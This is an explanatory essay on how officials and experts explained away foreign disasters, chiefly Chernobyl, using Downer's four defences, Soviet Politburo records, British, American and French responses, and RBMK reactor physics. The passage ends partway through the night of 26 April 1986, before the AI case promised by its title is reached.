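# Disowning foreign disasters: Chernobyl, Fukushima and the case of AI

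## What does it mean to disown a foreign disaster?

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Many Western officials later described this as "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident", a phrase John Downer reports in *Disowning Fukushima* (2013, printed in *Regulation & Governance* in 2014). The officials' own countries ran reactors too, and they told people at home that the fault lay with the Soviet Union and that the accident therefore had no bearing on a plant in France or Ohio.

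To disown a disaster is to explain it so that it does not count against one's own version of the technology or the experts who called that technology safe. As used here, the term does not imply bad faith, and an official who disowns an accident may be right. The Chernobyl reactor did differ from most Western ones. How much the difference mattered is an engineering question, and pointing out that the official's explanation was convenient does not answer it.

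The technology and the experts should be considered separately. A country may run reactors that have almost nothing in common with the one that blew up, yet rely on the same kind of calculation to conclude that its own are safe. The accident then provides little evidence about the country's reactors but possibly a good deal about its experts' methods. Downer focuses mostly on the methods, asking why the public and policymakers still trust nuclear risk calculations after accidents that were next to impossible according to those calculations.

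He also explains why reactor accidents need so much explanation. People expect airliners to crash occasionally and plan for it, so a single crash doesn't contradict what anyone believes about flying. But governments permit reactors, like dams and bridges, on the understanding that the chance of catastrophe is too small to worry about, and a single catastrophe casts doubt on that.

### Some vocabulary

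A power reactor produces heat in its core, the assembly of nuclear fuel where the chain reaction takes place. After the chain reaction is stopped, the used fuel is still radioactive and produces heat, so the plant must keep cooling the core. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts, which is called a meltdown. The containment is a strong, sealed structure around the reactor, designed to hold in radioactive material if this happens.

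The most common type of power reactor is the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water both to remove heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant where three cores melted after an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011, had reactors of this type. Chernobyl had RBMK reactors, a Soviet type that used water for cooling but graphite to slow the neutrons.

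Engineers build a plant to withstand a particular set of events, its design basis. If the design basis puts the worst expected flood at ten meters, the engineers must design for ten meters. A flood of twenty meters is "beyond design basis", and the plant is not guaranteed to survive it.

Probabilistic risk assessment uses the failure rates of a plant's parts to calculate how often the plant will fail. As a simplified example, suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once in ten years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the core melts only when all three sources fail together, the analyst multiplies 1/10 by 1/100 by 1/100 and gets one meltdown in 100,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If a flood cuts the outside supply and drowns both generators once in a thousand years, the true rate is about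 one meltdown in 1,000 years, a hundred times the analyst's figure. Every number the analyst used was correct, but the model left out the flood. Downer similarly argues that analysts add generous error margins to the quantities they know are uncertain, but that these margins give no protection against an event nobody thought to include.

By Downer's account, a 1975 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission established the method. Brookhaven National Laboratory, the Commission's preferred contractor for the work, said that predicting such probabilities from so little data would be "charlatanism". The Commission eventually replaced Brookhaven and kept the method. Before 2011, experts often cited a figure of one severe accident per 100,000 years for each operating reactor, and the French manufacturer Areva claimed one per 1.6 million years for a newer design.

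The historical record suggests that serious meltdowns are more frequent than these calculations imply. Downer's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014), an article for general readers in The Ecologist, gives two estimates of their actual rate: one in every 3,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600. In a world with 400 reactors, a rate of one in 100,000 would mean a severe accident every 250 years, while a rate of one in 3,000 would mean one every seven or eight years.

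The historical figures rest on a handful of events, though, so they depend on which events are counted. Disowning a disaster changes the figures by taking it out of the count. Downer found that Western experts routinely left Chernobyl out of their calculations, although his example is Indian. A nuclear commission's website compared the risk of living beside an "intelligently-designed (i.e., not RBMK)" plant to the risk of driving 125 feet, wording that excludes Chernobyl, the worst accident in the record.

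An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run it on their own machines.

### Four ways to do it

Downer sorts the public explanations of Fukushima into four arguments. He had nuclear assessments in mind, but the scheme works for any technology that experts have certified. Suppose a cable car falls in one country, and officials in another country with its own cable cars have to comment on it.

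The interpretive defense is the claim that the safety assessment did not fail. For example, someone might defend the rating of a cable that broke in a gust of 160 kilometers an hour by pointing out that it was rated only for gusts of 120. The argument is persuasive because the word "failure" is vague. Engineers design reactors to tolerate some broken parts and add a containment in case something larger breaks, so after an accident it can be quite reasonable to say that the system as a whole did its job. When the damage is too great for that, defenders can cite the design basis, the set of conditions the plant was designed to withstand, and argue that the engineers never said it could survive this event.

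People who use the relevance defense accept that the assessment failed, but claim that the system or its regulator was too different for the failure to bear on anyone else. An operator might say, "Their line hung from a single cable, and ours all have two." They may point to differences in the machine, its age, the inspectors or the national culture.

The compliance defense is that the system was sound and people broke the rules, for example by skipping a monthly inspection. Every assessment comes with conditions, such as proper maintenance and correct handling, and society mostly accepts them. The assessment therefore remains credible if someone can show that somebody broke a condition.

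People who use the redemption defense concede the most. They accept that there was a flaw but say that experts have found and fixed it, for example by replacing a faulty clamp on every line in the country.

In practice people combine these defenses. A compliance defense of a foreign accident usually includes a relevance defense, since the speaker means that crews at home do not skip inspections. Other combinations are harder to reconcile. Someone who says in March that the assessment never failed, and in September that experts have corrected it, must explain what needed correcting. Downer criticizes all four defenses as people used them after Fukushima, but he grants that each contains some truth. Regulators do differ, people do break rules, and calculations do improve with experience.

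### A fire in a clean room

Disowning a disaster doesn't require a government, a foreign country or anything to hide. In the 2006 chapter *Distancing Through Differencing*, Cook and Woods study a chemical fire at a large plant that made high-technology products. The fire broke out during maintenance on a processing machine in the plant's clean room, where the air is filtered for dust-sensitive work. Safety systems detected the fire and put it out by automatically shutting off the flow of reactants to the machine.

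Managers, safety officers and workers all had a chance to consider what the fire meant. Cook and Woods judged the organization effective by almost any standard, yet its people dwelt on differences in place, people, organization and circumstances between the incident and their own setting. Some of these differences were real and others imagined. Cook and Woods call this distancing through differencing. It led the reviewers to take a narrow view of a precursor, a small event that can warn of a larger one, and they learned much less from it than they could have about where an operation is brittle.

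A single case cannot show how common the habit is, but this one is useful because it was undramatic. There was no rival state to blame or frightened public to calm, yet competent people with good reason to learn from the fire distanced themselves from it.

Sidney Dekker (2002), in *The field guide to human error investigations*, describes a motive that could explain why people disown disasters. After an accident, what people believed about their system no longer matches what happened in it. Changing the belief is unpleasant and may be expensive, since budgets and policies depend on it. It is easier to explain the surprise away by blaming a few unreliable individuals. The organization then has no reason to change anything, and as far as learning goes, Dekker writes, "the mishap might as well not have happened".

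### Suspecting the thermometer

Disowning an accident is not necessarily a mental failing or a sign of dishonesty, because an accident has to be interpreted before it can count against a theory. Downer explains why it is too simple to reject a theory once experience contradicts it, a rule popularly attributed to the philosopher Karl Popper. By that rule, a single meltdown might be enough to discredit nuclear risk assessment. Downer's argument goes back to the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. If an amateur scientist measures the boiling point of water and gets 98 degrees Celsius, the thermometer is far more likely to be faulty than everyone else is to have been wrong about water.

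"Water boils at 100 degrees" predicts a thermometer reading only with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the thermometer works, the water is pure and the measurement is not taken at an altitude of 600 meters, where water boils at about 98 degrees. A wrong reading proves that the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The same logic applies to an accident abroad. "Our method of assessing reactors is reliable" predicts that a particular reactor will not melt down only if the assessors applied the method properly, the operators followed the rules and the builders kept to the design. After a meltdown, it is always possible to blame a failure of one of these assumptions instead of the method.

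An example shows how much the choice matters, using numbers that are invented except for the two accident rates. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that severe accidents happen once in 100,000 reactor-years, and gives the other 5 percent to the possibility that the rate is one in 3,000. Four hundred reactors then run for ten years, or 4,000 reactor-years in all. The chance of at least one severe accident in that time is about 4 percent at the low rate and about 74 percent at the high rate. If an accident happens, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038 with 0.05 × 0.74 = 0.037, so the person's confidence in the low rate should fall from 95 percent to about 50 percent. This assumes that the accident belongs in the sample, which the formula cannot determine. If the reactor that failed was truly a different kind of thing,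 the person can stay at about 95 percent.

So it is rational to suspect the thermometer, provided the amateur then checks it, for example by putting it in melting ice, where it ought to read zero. The excuse also becomes less plausible each time it is used. If four people with four different thermometers all get 98, they should consider whether the cause is the water or the altitude. Downer's complaint about nuclear power is of this kind. The fire at Windscale in England in 1957, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and the Chernobyl explosion were each treated as an exception, and by 2013 he thought the same was happening with Fukushima. Even so, in another paper on accounts of the Fukushima disaster, he argues that it is often more fruitful to temper charges of deception by recognizing how ambiguous complex technical claims are.

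### Testing a claimed difference

Checking a claim of the form "it happened there because of X, and we do not have X" means establishing that the difference exists, that the accident depended on it, and that no other route could lead to the same harm at home.

After a neighbor's house burns down, a man tells his family not to worry, because her house had old wiring and theirs is new.

He can look to see whether the difference exists. Perhaps a previous owner rewired the kitchen but not the bedrooms, in which case the claim is already doubtful.

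Dependence is about whether her house would still have burned with new wiring. If the fire began with a pan of oil on the stove, it would have, and the wiring, though old, is irrelevant. But this part of the test is easier to pass than it looks. Dekker argues that accidents have no single root cause, and that what investigators call the root cause is only the place where they stopped looking. A fire may have needed the old wiring and also an overloaded socket, a pile of newspapers and a dead smoke alarm. Someone who wants a reassuring difference can go down the list of conditions until he finds one that his own house lacks.

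That is why the third part matters. Even if her wiring was old and started the fire, the man may have a cracked chimney, or a son who smokes in bed, and no working smoke alarm. He has told his family that their house will not burn down, when he is only entitled to say that it will not burn down for the same reason as hers.

A claim should pass this part if the remaining routes to a house fire are much less likely than the one the difference closes off. If no route could remain, every claim would fail, since a house can always catch fire somehow. The harm also has to be described neither too narrowly nor too broadly. The man would pass automatically if the harm were "a fire caused by cloth-covered cable from 1950", and everybody would fail if it were "property damage". The right harm to ask about is the one his family fears, a fire that starts while they are asleep.

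The history of nuclear power has an example of the third part going wrong. In 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that the design of the RBMK made a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island "practically impossible". Downer says that Chernobyl disproved him three years later, though strictly it may not have, because the American core melted after a loss of cooling and the Soviet one was destroyed by a runaway surge of power. The claim could have been true of accidents like Three Mile Island and still have been worthless as reassurance about the RBMK's safety.

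The test fits the relevance defense most obviously, but the other three defenses also depend on claimed differences. In a compliance defense the difference is that people at home obey the rules, and in a redemption defense it is between the plant before and after the repair. Someone who makes the interpretive defense says that the event was bigger than the design allowed for, which reassures other countries only if events that big relative to their own designs cannot happen there.

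The fire also raises a question about the experts. Suppose one inspector had certified both houses as safe before the fire. Even if the man's wiring is new, his chimney is in perfect order, and the fire depended on the old wiring next door, his certificate still comes from an inspector who checked the neighbor's wiring and passed it.

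## How did governments explain the Chernobyl accident?

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, reactor number four at Chernobyl surged in power and exploded while staff were running a test on a turbine generator. The operators had broken rules, and the reactor's design made their mistakes far more dangerous than they would have been in most other plants. Soviet authorities publicly emphasized the operators' role, while Western authorities emphasized the design and the Soviet system behind it.

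The Soviet Union emphasized the operators' mistakes, which suited it because it depended on its RBMK reactors and could replace a shift crew much more easily than a fleet of reactors. Western countries emphasized the reactor's design. This suited them because they had no RBMKs, whereas their own operators also made mistakes.

### The first weeks

Two days after the explosion, Vladimir Dolgikh, a senior party official, briefed the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party. He reported a hydrogen explosion and added that "All work was being performed according to regulations," according to the National Security Archive's translation of *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986). His report implied that the operators were not to blame, but by July the official account was nearly the opposite.

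The same day, Soviet television carried a few sentences on the accident. According to the text kept by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, the announcer said that a reactor had been damaged, that the injured were being helped and that a government commission had been formed. He gave no cause and did not mention radiation. On 29 April, the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov described the event to the Politburo as "the biggest accident", according to the National Security Archive's *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (1986).

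Western leaders criticized Soviet silence about the accident before they said much about the reactor. On 3 May, at the Tokyo summit of industrial democracies, British prime minister Margaret Thatcher criticized the lack of information in a speech listed as LBC/IRN's *Margaret Thatcher on handling of Chernobyl* (1986). In his weekly radio address from Tokyo the next day, President Ronald Reagan contrasted the leaders of free nations, who were meeting to deal openly with common concerns, with a Soviet government of "secrecy and stubborn refusal" (Reagan Library, 1986). He said the Soviets owed the world an explanation.

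Reagan's complaint about Soviet secrecy was fair, since the fallout had crossed borders and neighboring countries needed to know what was in it. He made no claim about American reactors, so the complaint was not yet a defense of them. But it pointed to a difference between the two countries, and a listener who saw the accident as a matter of Soviet secrecy could easily move on to a relevance defense, concluding that it had little bearing on American reactors.

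Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, spoke about the accident on television on 14 May, eighteen days after the explosion. He condemned "a mountain of lies" and an "unbridled anti-Soviet campaign", citing reports of thousands of deaths as an example, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gorbachev Says the ‘Worst Is Over,’ Blasts West ‘Lies’*. He also insisted that Moscow had released details as fast as it learned them. The White House replied that it had not tried to gain politically from the tragedy. In the same statement, kept by the Reagan Library, it blamed any errors in news reports on the "extreme secrecy" of the first days.

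Both sides were partly right. The head of the American nuclear industry's trade body complained that year about wildly inflated casualty figures in the American press. Gorbachev had claimed that Moscow acted promptly, but he later asked his officials privately why it had first heard about the radioactive cloud from the Swedes. The British embassy in Moscow found "no real hint of apology" in his speech, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's summary of *UKE Moscow telegram to FCO* (2017).

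In one line of the speech that doesn't fit the pattern, Gorbachev said that "we have confronted in reality the sinister power of uncontrolled nuclear energy" (quoted in Time's *Gorbachev Goes on the Offensive*). Here he attributed the danger to the technology itself, not to a careless crew or a particular reactor. He probably had arms control in mind. The Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons and wanted the United States to do the same. Presenting the danger as common to everything nuclear supported that campaign, though the line would have been awkward to repeat to people living near the other Soviet reactors.

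### What the Politburo heard in private

On 3 July the Politburo met in secret to hear Boris Shcherbina, deputy head of government, present the findings of the official inquiry. The working notes, in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), contain a much fuller explanation than the Soviet public got.

Shcherbina said that the staff had crudely violated procedures and that the reactor had serious design flaws, but that "these causes are not equivalent" and the operators' mistakes were the key one. He described at length how the operators had switched off the emergency cooling system, run the reactor with too few control rods in the core and carried out a badly drafted test without the required approvals. None of this happened in a sudden crisis, he said, so nobody could plead stress or confusion.

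Shcherbina then turned to the reactor. When steam bubbles formed in its cooling water, the chain reaction sped up, and this effect was twice as strong in operation as the designers had projected. The control rods could initially speed up the reaction as they entered the core. Operators received information on the rods only every five to seven minutes, though they sometimes had only seconds to act. A group of experts had concluded that the reactor was incompatible with modern safety requirements and that international inspectors would "ostracize" it. Shcherbina himself concluded that "RBMK reactors are potentially dangerous".

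His figures also make it harder to blame the crew for everything. He attributed 35 of Chernobyl's 104 emergency shutdowns in the previous five-year plan period to staff negligence, which leaves about two-thirds with other causes.

The argument that followed was partly between the Ministry of Energy, which ran the power station, and the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design and whose name concealed its nuclear work. Alexander Meshkov, first deputy minister of Medium Machine Building, made the compliance defense: "If one follows the rules strictly then the reactor is safe." When Gorbachev asked who was responsible for the 104 shutdowns, Meshkov replied that the station belonged to the Ministry of Energy. His minister, Efim Slavsky, said that the first reactor of this kind had run for thirty years without trouble. He called the RBMK "a durable good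 reactor" and asked what they had done to it at Chernobyl.

Soviet officials were disowning the accident among themselves before anyone explained it to foreigners. Meshkov and Slavsky attributed it to the Energy Ministry, much as Western officials would later attribute it to the Soviet Union. Gorbachev noticed this and told Meshkov that his approach was "to shift all the blame onto those who operated the station".

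Blaming the accident on people who broke the rules is convincing only if the rules were sound and those people could have known what they were for. The station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told the same meeting that he had not known why there was a minimum number of control rods, that he had thought the emergency shutdown button very reliable, and that he had not known about a similar event at the Leningrad station in 1975. An article in Nuclear Engineering International later made the stronger claim that the reactor's documents never warned operators that the shutdown system could increase the reactor's power when too few rods were in the core.

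The commission proposed to build no new RBMK stations, finish the six reactors already under construction and modify the rest. This is a redemption defense. The modifications would make the reactors less economical, and Gorbachev told the meeting that Viktor Sidorenko, a senior nuclear regulator, had written that RBMKs would fall short of modern international standards even after reconstruction. Meshkov answered that they should hear from other scientists too.

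### What the public and the foreigners heard

In findings published on 19 July, the Politburo attributed the accident to "a series of gross breaches of the reactor operational regulations by workers", according to the Los Angeles Times report *Soviets Blame Atom Disaster on Negligence* (1986). It also promised a trial, retraining for plant workers and a new ministry for nuclear power. The newspaper's account of the statement mentions no design flaw, although the four officials whom the Politburo dismissed included Meshkov and Ivan Yemelyanov, the deputy director of the institute that had designed the reactor.

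The Soviet government gave foreign experts a fuller account. In late August a delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented a 382-page report at the Vienna headquarters of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for civil nuclear power. British diplomats there found the presentations "serious and well-prepared", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's summary of *UKMIS Vienna telegram 12 to FCO* (2017). In the Los Angeles Times article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, experts who had read the report said it put heavy emphasis on the operators' negligence. But it also listed technical fixes for the 21 similar reactors running or under construction, including more control rods, better automatic shutdown and more highly enriched fuel, which would weaken the reactor's tendency to surge. There was no sign of a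 plan to build containments around the reactors, which would have been very expensive.

John Gittus, a safety director at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, attended the IAEA's review meeting on the accident and wrote an account of it for British officials, *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). He recorded Legasov as saying that without nuclear power the Soviet Union would be "unable to master" the next stage of its development. In a summary, the authority's staff noted that the Soviet experts had openly stated that the reactor design had deficiencies, which, together with operator errors and "a deliberate flouting of safety instructions", had led to the accident. Half of the RBMKs, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, were out of service until improvements were made.

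The Soviet position in Vienna therefore combined two defenses. The compliance defense explained why the accident had happened, and the redemption defense explained why the other reactors could keep running. The two are consistent only if the speaker admits that the reactor had a flaw, because there is little reason to spend money rebuilding 21 reactors that are safe whenever people follow the rules. Legasov's delegation admitted the flaw, which Meshkov had resisted doing.

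The Vienna account was still more comfortable than the one the Politburo had heard. RBMKs supplied about half of the country's nuclear electricity, and Shcherbina had warned that building fewer of them would mean burning more gas and coal. A former Soviet nuclear safety official later told Nuclear Engineering International that the Vienna account of the causes was falsified. He said one of his inspectors had identified the defect in the control rods and found that the designers themselves had flagrantly violated safety rules. Shcherbina had described the control rod defect to the Politburo seven weeks before the Vienna meeting.

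In July 1987, a court in the town of Chernobyl sentenced Bryukhanov, his chief engineer Nikolai Fomin and Fomin's deputy Anatoly Dyatlov, who had been in charge of the test, to ten years each in a labor camp. Three others, including a state safety inspector, received five, three and two years. None of the reactor's designers was tried. A criminal court has to try individuals for what they did, so a narrow verdict was to be expected. But because the state had also built the reactor, written the rules and run the inquiry, the verdict left the compliance defense as the official history.

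### Britain and the two cigarettes

The most prominent British voice was Lord Marshall, chairman of the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state company that supplied electricity in England and Wales. He had coordinated the task force that settled the design of Sizewell B, Britain's first pressurized water reactor, the most common kind of light-water reactor (Churchill Archives Centre, 2025). After Chernobyl, the CEGB was still waiting for the government to decide whether it could build the reactor.

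In the autumn 1986 issue of the IAEA's quarterly bulletin, Marshall wrote that the West had not adopted the Chernobyl reactor type and that Western regulators would probably not have licensed it readily. He argued that the accident might therefore prove to have little relevance from a purely technical standpoint. This is a hedged relevance defense. Marshall still expected to learn from the evacuation, the spread of the cloud and the handling of the emergency, and he thought the lessons would be more about institutions and organization than engineering. He saw the need for nuclear power as unchanged.

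In the same article, however, he said that the accident at Three Mile Island, also foreign, had been technically relevant and had taught valuable lessons about design. That reactor was a pressurized water reactor, the kind he wanted to build, so he would have had more reason to disown that accident than Chernobyl. Because he accepted that it was relevant, his remarks on the RBMK are somewhat more credible, although by 1986 the industry could say that it had absorbed the lessons of Three Mile Island, which it could not yet say of Chernobyl.

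Marshall also argued that the accident was not bad enough to matter, a claim that falls outside the four defenses. Experts had estimated that the fallout would cause some tens of extra cancer deaths in Britain over forty years, and he compared the risk to smoking one or two cigarettes in a lifetime. The comparison was so reassuring, he noted, that people thought it must be wrong. He concluded that the industry's biggest task was to improve the public's understanding of risk. An official can argue that an accident was tolerable while accepting that it could happen again. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) treats the claim that nuclear accidents are tolerable as a separate line of defense from the claim that they will not recur.

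In Parliament the claims were less hedged. On 20 November 1986 a peer said that numerous experts had told a House of Lords committee that no such accident could happen in the main Western types of reactor, according to Hansard (1986), the record of parliamentary debates. Six days later Viscount Davidson, answering questions for the government, attributed the accident to design weaknesses combined with deliberate failures by staff, which was close to the Soviet account in Vienna. But he drew a different conclusion, that Chernobyl was no measure of what an accident at a British plant would be, and said, "Even the Russians have said that Chernobyl could not happen outside Russia."

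By November, the Soviet and British explanations of the accident supported each other. A British minister cited the Soviet authorities that month to argue that British reactors were safe, although Western governments had accused those authorities in May of hiding the truth about the accident.

Lord Jenkins of Putney pointed out to Davidson that human error occurs all over the world and in every technology. Davidson began to reply that British precautions made a serious accident "very likely indeed", and had to correct himself. Another peer asked if he could rule out a similar accident through human error at any present or future British station. According to Hansard, Davidson conceded that a flat denial would be unwise, but added, "so far as I know I do rule it out".

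His better answer to Jenkins came a little later. He said British reactors tolerated what operators did and would shut down automatically if they made a mistake. A relevance defense here depends on that kind of difference, because British operators did not have to be more careful than Soviet ones if their reactors were less sensitive to carelessness. He did not rest the case on graphite, and could hardly have done so, because most British reactors also used it, although they were cooled with gas.

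Nobody in this exchange asked how the safety figures had been worked out. Davidson referred to the "one-in-a-million accident" for which Britain prepared its emergency plans, and said that even this would be unlikely to have much effect beyond two or three miles. According to an article in The Spectator (1986), the CEGB put the risk of a serious accident at Sizewell B at less than one in a million years. The article's writer was not persuaded, because he thought an accident like Chernobyl could in theory happen in the planned British reactors despite their different design. He also noted that problems developed much faster in pressurized water reactors than in Britain's gas-cooled ones.

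The British nuclear program went ahead. Peter Walker, the energy secretary, had said after Chernobyl that giving up nuclear power would leave future generations "a world in deep and probably irreversible decline", and in March 1987 he approved Sizewell B. Marshall still tried to learn from the accident. He thought the RBMK held few lessons for British engineers, but he evidently believed that its operators and his own could learn from each other. According to *The Outcome of the Accident*, by Gittus's team, he and the head of the Soviet delegation discussed joint work in Vienna, including a workshop on how operators interact with their machines. In 1989 the world's plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to cooperate on safety. Marshall was one of the initiators and its first chairman, according to *First Chairman*, an account of the association's origins.

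### The United States and the choice of a difference

Carl Walske, president of the American nuclear industry's trade body, the Atomic Industrial Forum, wrote in the same issue of the IAEA's bulletin as Marshall. In *Lessons of Chernobyl*, he argued that the light-water reactor was different enough from the RBMK "to disqualify summary calls for changes in regulatory requirements". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American commercial reactors, had found no reason to change any of its rules. In late spring its commissioners had voted 4–0 to let a new plant, Catawba 2, run at full power.

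Walske wrote that safety depended on more than whether a plant used graphite or water to slow its neutrons, and that concentrating on single features of this kind could lead to "inappropriate conclusions". An American had obvious reason to be careful, because the US Department of Energy's N-reactor in Washington State used graphite and was cooled by water in pressure tubes, like the RBMK. Blaming graphite for the Chernobyl explosion would also have raised doubts about the N-reactor. Walske said the N-reactor was better than the RBMK in several features that affect safety.

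He preferred to emphasize a difference in philosophy. Soviet engineers, he said, concentrated on preventing accidents, while American engineers also planned to limit the damage if prevention failed. He added that the United States had probably already learned most of Chernobyl's lessons from Three Mile Island. This is a redemption defense, but the fixes it relies on followed an earlier accident.

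He also said that his confidence came from systematic analysis of "all possible ways" in which a safety system could fail, and was "not derived from actual experience with nuclear plant accidents", which were fortunately few. Such analysis, which includes probabilistic risk assessment, could cover only the failures that analysts had thought of. Someone who reasons like this can study a foreign accident with interest, but it's hard to see how the accident could lower confidence that didn't come from accidents.

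The NRC's staff took longer and were more thorough. They published a draft for comment in September 1987 and their final study, *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation*, in April 1989. Their first conclusion was that "No immediate changes are needed" in the rules for the design or operation of American commercial reactors, because these differed from the RBMK in several ways. In American reactors the chain reaction generally slows when steam bubbles form, whereas in the RBMK it accelerates. American plants also had containments, a larger margin for shutting down and tighter control over what operators could do. The staff held that American designs had "largely anticipated and accommodated" the causes of Chernobyl. This version of the relevance defense adds to the claim that the reactors were different a claim that American experts had already considered the problem.

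However, the staff also wrote in the same study that American controls over operators were adequate "if properly implemented". After Three Mile Island, the NRC had ordered plants to adopt new emergency procedures. Ten years later, some plants had not done so, and NRC auditors had found deficiencies at several others. That weakens Walske's claim that the country had already learned these lessons.

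The staff also recommended much further work. Chernobyl had exploded at low power, but American analysts often found that an accident at full power was the worst case and used it to represent the others. The staff now wanted them to review accidents that begin at low power or during shutdown, especially when some safety equipment is unavailable. This lesson applies to any reactor design, because it concerns which accidents experts choose to analyze. The staff also recommended re-examining sudden power surges, the approval of unusual tests, firefighting in high radiation, and plans for contaminated food and relocation. But they kept the ten-mile emergency planning zone, partly because they considered the Chernobyl release specific to the RBMK.

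NRC staff noted in a description of the follow-up program that most of these issues were already on the agency's list. Three years later, they published a *Summary of Chernobyl Followup Research Activities* (1992). The agency kept its rules but used the accident to check them.

The biggest American change was at the N-reactor, the US plant that most resembled Chernobyl. The Department of Energy shut it down in January 1987 for safety improvements and never restarted it. The NRC's study did not cover the department's reactors, so the official finding that Chernobyl called for no immediate changes did not take into account the shutdown that had already happened. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's current trade body, still tells readers in a fact sheet, *Chernobyl Accident and Its Consequences*, that such an accident "could not occur in the United States".

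### France and the distance from Ukraine

France had more at stake than Britain or the United States. According to figures printed in The Spectator, nuclear power provided about 65 percent of French electricity at the end of 1985, compared with 19 percent in Britain and under 16 percent in the United States. France had 43 reactors and was building 19 more.

French officials are best remembered for their statements about the fallout. Radioactive dust had been falling on eastern France and Corsica for days when the Ministry of Agriculture falsely announced, on 6 May 1986, that French territory had been completely spared because of its distance from the accident. The state radiation protection service, under Pierre Pellerin, did report a rise in radioactivity but said it had no significance for public health.

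The ministry's claim does not fit any of the four defenses because it was about where the fallout went, not why the reactor exploded. Pellerin's was another argument from tolerability, but without the comparison to cigarettes. Both claims were riskier than a relevance defense in one respect, because anyone with the right instrument could measure the radioactivity of a French field, while an outsider cannot easily check what a Soviet control rod does.

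Électricité de France, the state electricity company, could also argue that Chernobyl was not relevant to its reactors. Its newer ones were pressurized water reactors with containments, so the American argument about the RBMK applied to them with little change. But the company needed this defense less than the CEGB did. The Spectator's writer observed that nuclear power had become an election issue in Britain but not in France. Marshall's explanation was that France had no oil, gas or coal to fall back on, so it had to make its nuclear program work.

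## How much of Chernobyl was peculiar to the Soviet reactor?

Western officials who blamed the Soviet reactor in 1986 had a stronger case than they knew. Its control rods had a defect that probably turned a dangerous situation into an explosion. Shcherbina described the defect to the Politburo, but the Soviet delegation in Vienna did not mention it.

Much of the evidence comes from two reports by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the IAEA. The first is the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. The second, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, revises the first and includes a 1991 report by a commission of the Soviet safety regulator.

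### How an RBMK could run away

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and they do so much more readily after a moderator such as graphite or water slows them down. In the RBMK, graphite did almost all of the slowing, and the cooling water affected the chain reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. If the water boiled, the steam bubbles that replaced it absorbed far fewer neutrons, so the power rose and more water boiled. Engineers call the bubbles voids, and a reactor whose chain reaction speeds up as they form has a positive void coefficient. Light-water reactors normally have a negative one because their water is also the moderator, so the chain reaction slows without it.

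The danger depends on the size of the effect. Less than one percent of a reactor's neutrons appear with a delay, typically of some seconds. As long as the chain reaction needs these delayed neutrons to grow, the power changes slowly enough for machinery to respond. If something boosts the reaction by more than their share, the reaction no longer needs them, and the power can multiply many times in a second. According to INSAG-7, losing all the cooling water in an RBMK with partly used fuel would have boosted the reaction by four to five times that share. The reactor's design documents gave the void coefficient as negative, but Soviet engineers had been measuring it since 1973 and had found large positive values. The Soviet commission traced these to a wish to get more energy out of each load of fuel.

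At high power the reactor stayed stable because hotter fuel slows the chain reaction. Below about 20 percent of full power, the bubbles had a stronger effect than the fuel temperature.

Most of the control rods had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it. The graphite kept water out of the space that the absorber left when operators raised it, which made each rod more effective. But when a rod was all the way up, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-meter core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, which sped up the chain reaction at the bottom of the core. The core was so large that its top and bottom could behave almost like separate reactors, so the absorber entering at the top did not prevent a surge below. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

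This made it important to keep enough rods partly inserted, and the rules required the equivalent of at least 15. Rods already in the core could start absorbing neutrons at once, and they also kept the void coefficient down. The operators knew only that the minimum helped them spread the power evenly. The computer that calculated the equivalent number of inserted rods was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

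The RBMK had no full containment, though strong rooms enclosed parts of the cooling system. The space around the core could cope with steam from two of the more than 1,600 fuel channels breaking at once. If more broke, the pressure would lift the heavy plate on top of the reactor, and the rising plate would tear open all the other channels. The commission still declined to say that a full containment would have greatly reduced the consequences, because nobody had seriously studied the question.

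### The night of 26 April

The test was meant to find out whether a turbine still spinning after its steam supply had stopped could power the cooling pumps until emergency generators took over. At 01:06 on 25 April the staff began to reduce the reactor's heat output from its full 3,200 megawatts, and they had reached half power before 04:00. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The grid controller in Kiev then asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor stayed at half power until 23:10.

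At 00:28 on 26 April, with the power at about 500 megawatts, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another and the power fell to about 30. Xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, so the staff had to pull out more control rods to raise the power again. By 01:03 they had steadied it at 200 megawatts, although the plan called for at least 700. They started the seventh cooling pump at 01:03 and the eighth at 01:07. The core now held very little steam, and the water entering it was only about three degrees below boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam.

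Data that the plant's computer recorded at 01:22:30 later showed that the equivalent of only eight rods remained in the core.

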